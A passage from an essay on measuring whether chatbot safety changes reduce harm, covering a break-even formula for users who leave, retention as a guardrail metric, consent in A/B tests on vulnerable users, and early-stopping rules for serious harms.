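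The objection is sound, and a company can estimate how much it matters. Let $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be the rates of harm with the old and new versions, and $h_{\text{other}}$ the rate among people who move elsewhere. The change reduces harm overall as long as the share of people who leave because of it is below

$$\frac{h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{other}} - h_{\text{new}}}.$$

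If the new version cuts the rate from 2% to 1%, and the rate elsewhere is 4%, the change is worthwhile unless more than a third of these users leave. If it cuts the rate only to 1.9%, the change does more harm than good once more than about 5% leave.

Retention, particularly among higher-risk users, therefore belongs among the guardrail metrics for a safety change. If it falls, the company should find out where people went before deciding whether to stop the release. Some may have switched to a worse chatbot, while others may have started talking to a friend or a therapist. A follow-up survey that includes people who left would help distinguish the two. Comparisons such as Transluce's can show whether the likely alternatives give worse replies. Without such evidence, a company could reject any safety change that loses users by arguing that they may have gone to a worse chatbot.

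Some safety changes may hardly affect a chatbot's appeal. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. With GPT-5.5 Instant, these notes improved the safe-response score by 39% on scripted tests about suicide and self-harm and by 52% on tests about harming others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. That result doesn't show how people in a crisis reacted, and they are the users most likely to notice the difference and leave.

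### Experimenting on people who could be harmed

Measuring harm in an experiment means waiting for some people to come to harm, possibly because of the version they were given. A common reply is that companies change their chatbots all the time, and giving a new version to 1% of users exposes far fewer people than releasing it to everyone without measuring the harm. This is a good argument for testing a change that the company expects to be safe and would otherwise release. It doesn't justify building a more manipulative chatbot to see how much damage it does, or withholding a fix that the company has good reason to think works.

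Consent is harder to obtain in an A/B test than in a research trial. People in the four-week trial of friendly chatbots had agreed to take part, whereas users in an ordinary A/B test usually don't know they're in one. Asking every user for specific consent would make the test less representative, and people who know that researchers are studying their attachment to a chatbot may behave differently. A company could instead recruit volunteers for long or intrusive studies, and limit tests without specific consent to changes it considers at least as safe as the current version. It could also leave out teenagers and people who have recently shown signs of a crisis. The results wouldn't apply to those groups, so the company would need other evidence before giving them the new version.

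Somebody should also watch for serious cases during the test, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on the release. People in danger need help whichever group they are in, even though helping them reduces the harm the experiment can detect.

The company should decide in advance when it will stop the test. If analysts stop the first time the difference is significant at the 5% level, checking the results ten times at even intervals raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. For very serious harms, the company could use a simple rule. With two groups of equal size, it could stop the test if at least 9 of the first 10 cases, or at least 15 of the first 20, occur among people with the new version. If the two versions are equally safe, this rule stops the test less than 3% of the time. If the new version triples the risk, it stops the test by the twentieth case about 63% of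 the time.

A more sensitive rule would protect more people but also stop more tests of harmless changes. For suicide attempts, a company should probably accept those extra false alarms, since a false alarm only delays a release. It should not stop a test early just because the new version looks safer, because with few cases it can easily look safer by chance.
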